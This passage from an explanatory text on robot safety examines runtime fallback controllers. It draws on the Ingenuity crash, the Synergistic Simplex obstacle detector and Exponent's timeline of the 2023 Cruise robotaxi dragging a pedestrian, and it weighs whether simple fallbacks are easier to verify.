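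A computer crash can stop both the learned policy and the fallback controller from issuing commands. Some robots run their policies on a remote server, and a network failure cuts these robots off from their policies. *Physical AI* therefore requires that a robot's emergency response still work when the robot is disconnected.

The last flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, in January 2024, provides a documented example of a bad state estimate. Ingenuity estimated its velocity by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera, but on this flight it was over steep sand ripples with few features to track. According to NASA, the most likely explanation for the crash is that the navigation system had too little information. Ingenuity was not a test of reinforcement learning, but switching controllers would probably not have helped, because the obvious fallback for a helicopter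 is to land, and landing safely required the same velocity estimates.

### A separate obstacle detector

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, address part of this problem by giving the safeguard its own obstacle detector. Sha, who helped develop the original Simplex architecture, is one of the researchers. Their simulated car has a learned driving system and a simpler program that groups laser measurements into obstacles by their geometry. The program does not identify the obstacles, but earlier work established that it always detects one of height y at distance x if

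y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program.

This rule determines how fast the car may drive. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, the program is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high within 30 metres. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from 15 metres per second. For an obstacle 30 centimetres high, the guaranteed range is 10 metres and the safe speed drops to 7.8 metres per second.

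An earlier design, Perception Simplex, had no information about lanes, so it could brake for an obstacle in an adjacent lane. The new design uses the learned system's estimate of the lanes to brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignore the rest. It can also send the obstacle's position to the learned planner, which may then steer round it before the safeguard has to stop the car.

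A safeguard that uses learned information risks sharing a fault with the system it checks. Bansal and colleagues therefore exclude from the safeguard any information that the learned obstacle detector also depends on, such as the output of a shared preprocessing step. They allow the lane estimate because obstacle detection does not depend on it.

In the tests, the learned system was made to overlook a stationary obstacle, and each design had ten runs. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected learned system hit it every time. The two protected designs never hit it, but they never finished the route either, because each run ended when the car stopped. When the obstacle was beside the lane, none of the cars hit it. The unprotected system finished all ten runs, the new design finished seven and Perception Simplex finished one. In a different simulator, with a planner that could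 use the obstacle's position, the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

The separate detector protects the car against errors in the learned software but not against a broken laser, because both systems use laser data. The proof assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles stand still. In the main tests, the same neural network also produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections, so one fault could plausibly affect both.

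Suppose a lane error causes an accident 10% of the time, an overlooked obstacle causes one 80% of the time, and a lane error disables the safeguard half the time. If both errors occur together, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give an accident risk of 82% without a safeguard, 10% with Perception Simplex and 46% with the new design. The added risk is large with these numbers, although Bansal and colleagues call it marginal.

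The best remedy for a sensor fault is a sensor that works on a different principle. An ultrasonic sensor could detect a glass door that a laser misses. A contact bumper wired directly to the brakes would work even if the main computer crashed, provided the robot was moving slowly enough that a touch would be harmless.

### A fallback that was wrong for the situation

In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged an injured woman about 6 metres while carrying out a fallback manoeuvre. The accident is a well-documented case of a fallback causing harm, although it involved a road vehicle and was not a test of reinforcement learning. The engineering firm Exponent analysed it in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. The table gives Exponent's timeline.

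| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven car in the next lane hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles (30 kilometres) per hour |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers an immediate stop |
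| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her. But an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software chose between staying still and pulling over, partly according to where on the car the impact had occurred. It worked out this location from the object's tracked position just before impact. The woman was lying on the road, and the laser sensors had a clear view only of her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision and chose to pull over. If it had recorded a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop.

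A map error contributed. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but the map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not recognise that they belonged to a person.

Pulling over was supposed to bring the Cruise robotaxi to a minimum risk condition, out of the way of traffic, but this makes sense only if nobody is trapped under the vehicle. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) argues that pulling over is far from an all-purpose way to minimise risk. He accepts the basic facts in a report paid for by Cruise but warns that it is likely to favour the company.

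Cruise recalled the software on 950 driving systems and developed an update that would have kept the taxi stationary. It estimated that the original fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. The accident was the first pedestrian injury in over 5 million miles of driving. The chance of such a collision within 5 million miles would be about 39% at a rate of one per 10 million miles and about 5% at one per 100 million. The accident therefore fits the higher rate better, though a single event is weak evidence.

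As a broader remedy, Koopman recommends keeping the car still after an injury until a human driver or a remote operator has assessed the situation. The taxi requested remote help but started moving without waiting for an answer. He also suggests that the software account for people it has recently stopped tracking.

A car that waits blocks the lane, which can be a serious nuisance and can delay an ambulance. A designer can weigh this against the harm of moving when someone is trapped under the car. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about one in 10,000. Staying still can also be wrong, since a car on a railway crossing has to move.

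The office robot could make a similar mistake. Its laser covers only the half-circle ahead, so a fallback that backs away from an obstacle moves the robot into space it has not measured. If a child were sitting behind the robot, stopping would be safer than backing away.

Sometimes the fallback is suitable but not capable enough. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 failed simulated drives, 21 of which involved dense traffic. The fallback took over in all 30 but could not recover. Because the analysis covers only failures, it does not show how often the fallback works. It suggests that better alarms would not have been enough, and the paper recommends stronger recovery controllers and new route plans.

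### Whether a simple fallback is easier to examine

Supporters of simple fallbacks could reply that engineers can at least find these faults. Anyone who reads a rule such as "pull over after a side collision" can ask what happens if the software mistakes a frontal collision for a side one. Nobody can read a large neural network this way, and Bansal and colleagues point out that methods for proving properties of networks do not scale to the large ones used in driving. Simplicity also helps after an accident. Exponent traced the dragging to a specific wrong decision, and Cruise developed a fix within a month.

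This argument is good when the whole chain from sensor to brakes is simple enough to examine. Cruise's choice between stopping and pulling over was easy to understand, but it relied on object tracking and a detailed map, and both were wrong that night. The detector in Synergistic Simplex comes closer to being simple enough because its guarantee follows from geometry, but that guarantee covers only stationary obstacles that are tall enough for their distance.

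Engineers also have to consider the right situations a fallback may face. Cruise staff called the accident scenario unrealistic in their initial analysis, but Koopman argues it is foreseeable that a driver could knock a pedestrian into another lane. A hazard analysis that included a person under the car could have exposed the problem before anyone was hurt.

The argument is much weaker when the fallback is itself a neural network, as in the humanoids' stopping and falling policies, because engineers then have to rely on tests.

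Even a simple fallback may need to be checked again when engineers update the task policy. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends checking detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery together after any change to the policy, monitor or fallback. Bastani's proof for shielding holds for any task policy, so it still applies after an update if its other assumptions hold. Good results from earlier tests may not still apply, because a faster policy can take the robot into states that the fallback never had to handle, as happened when the blended racing car entered bends too fast for its cautious controller.
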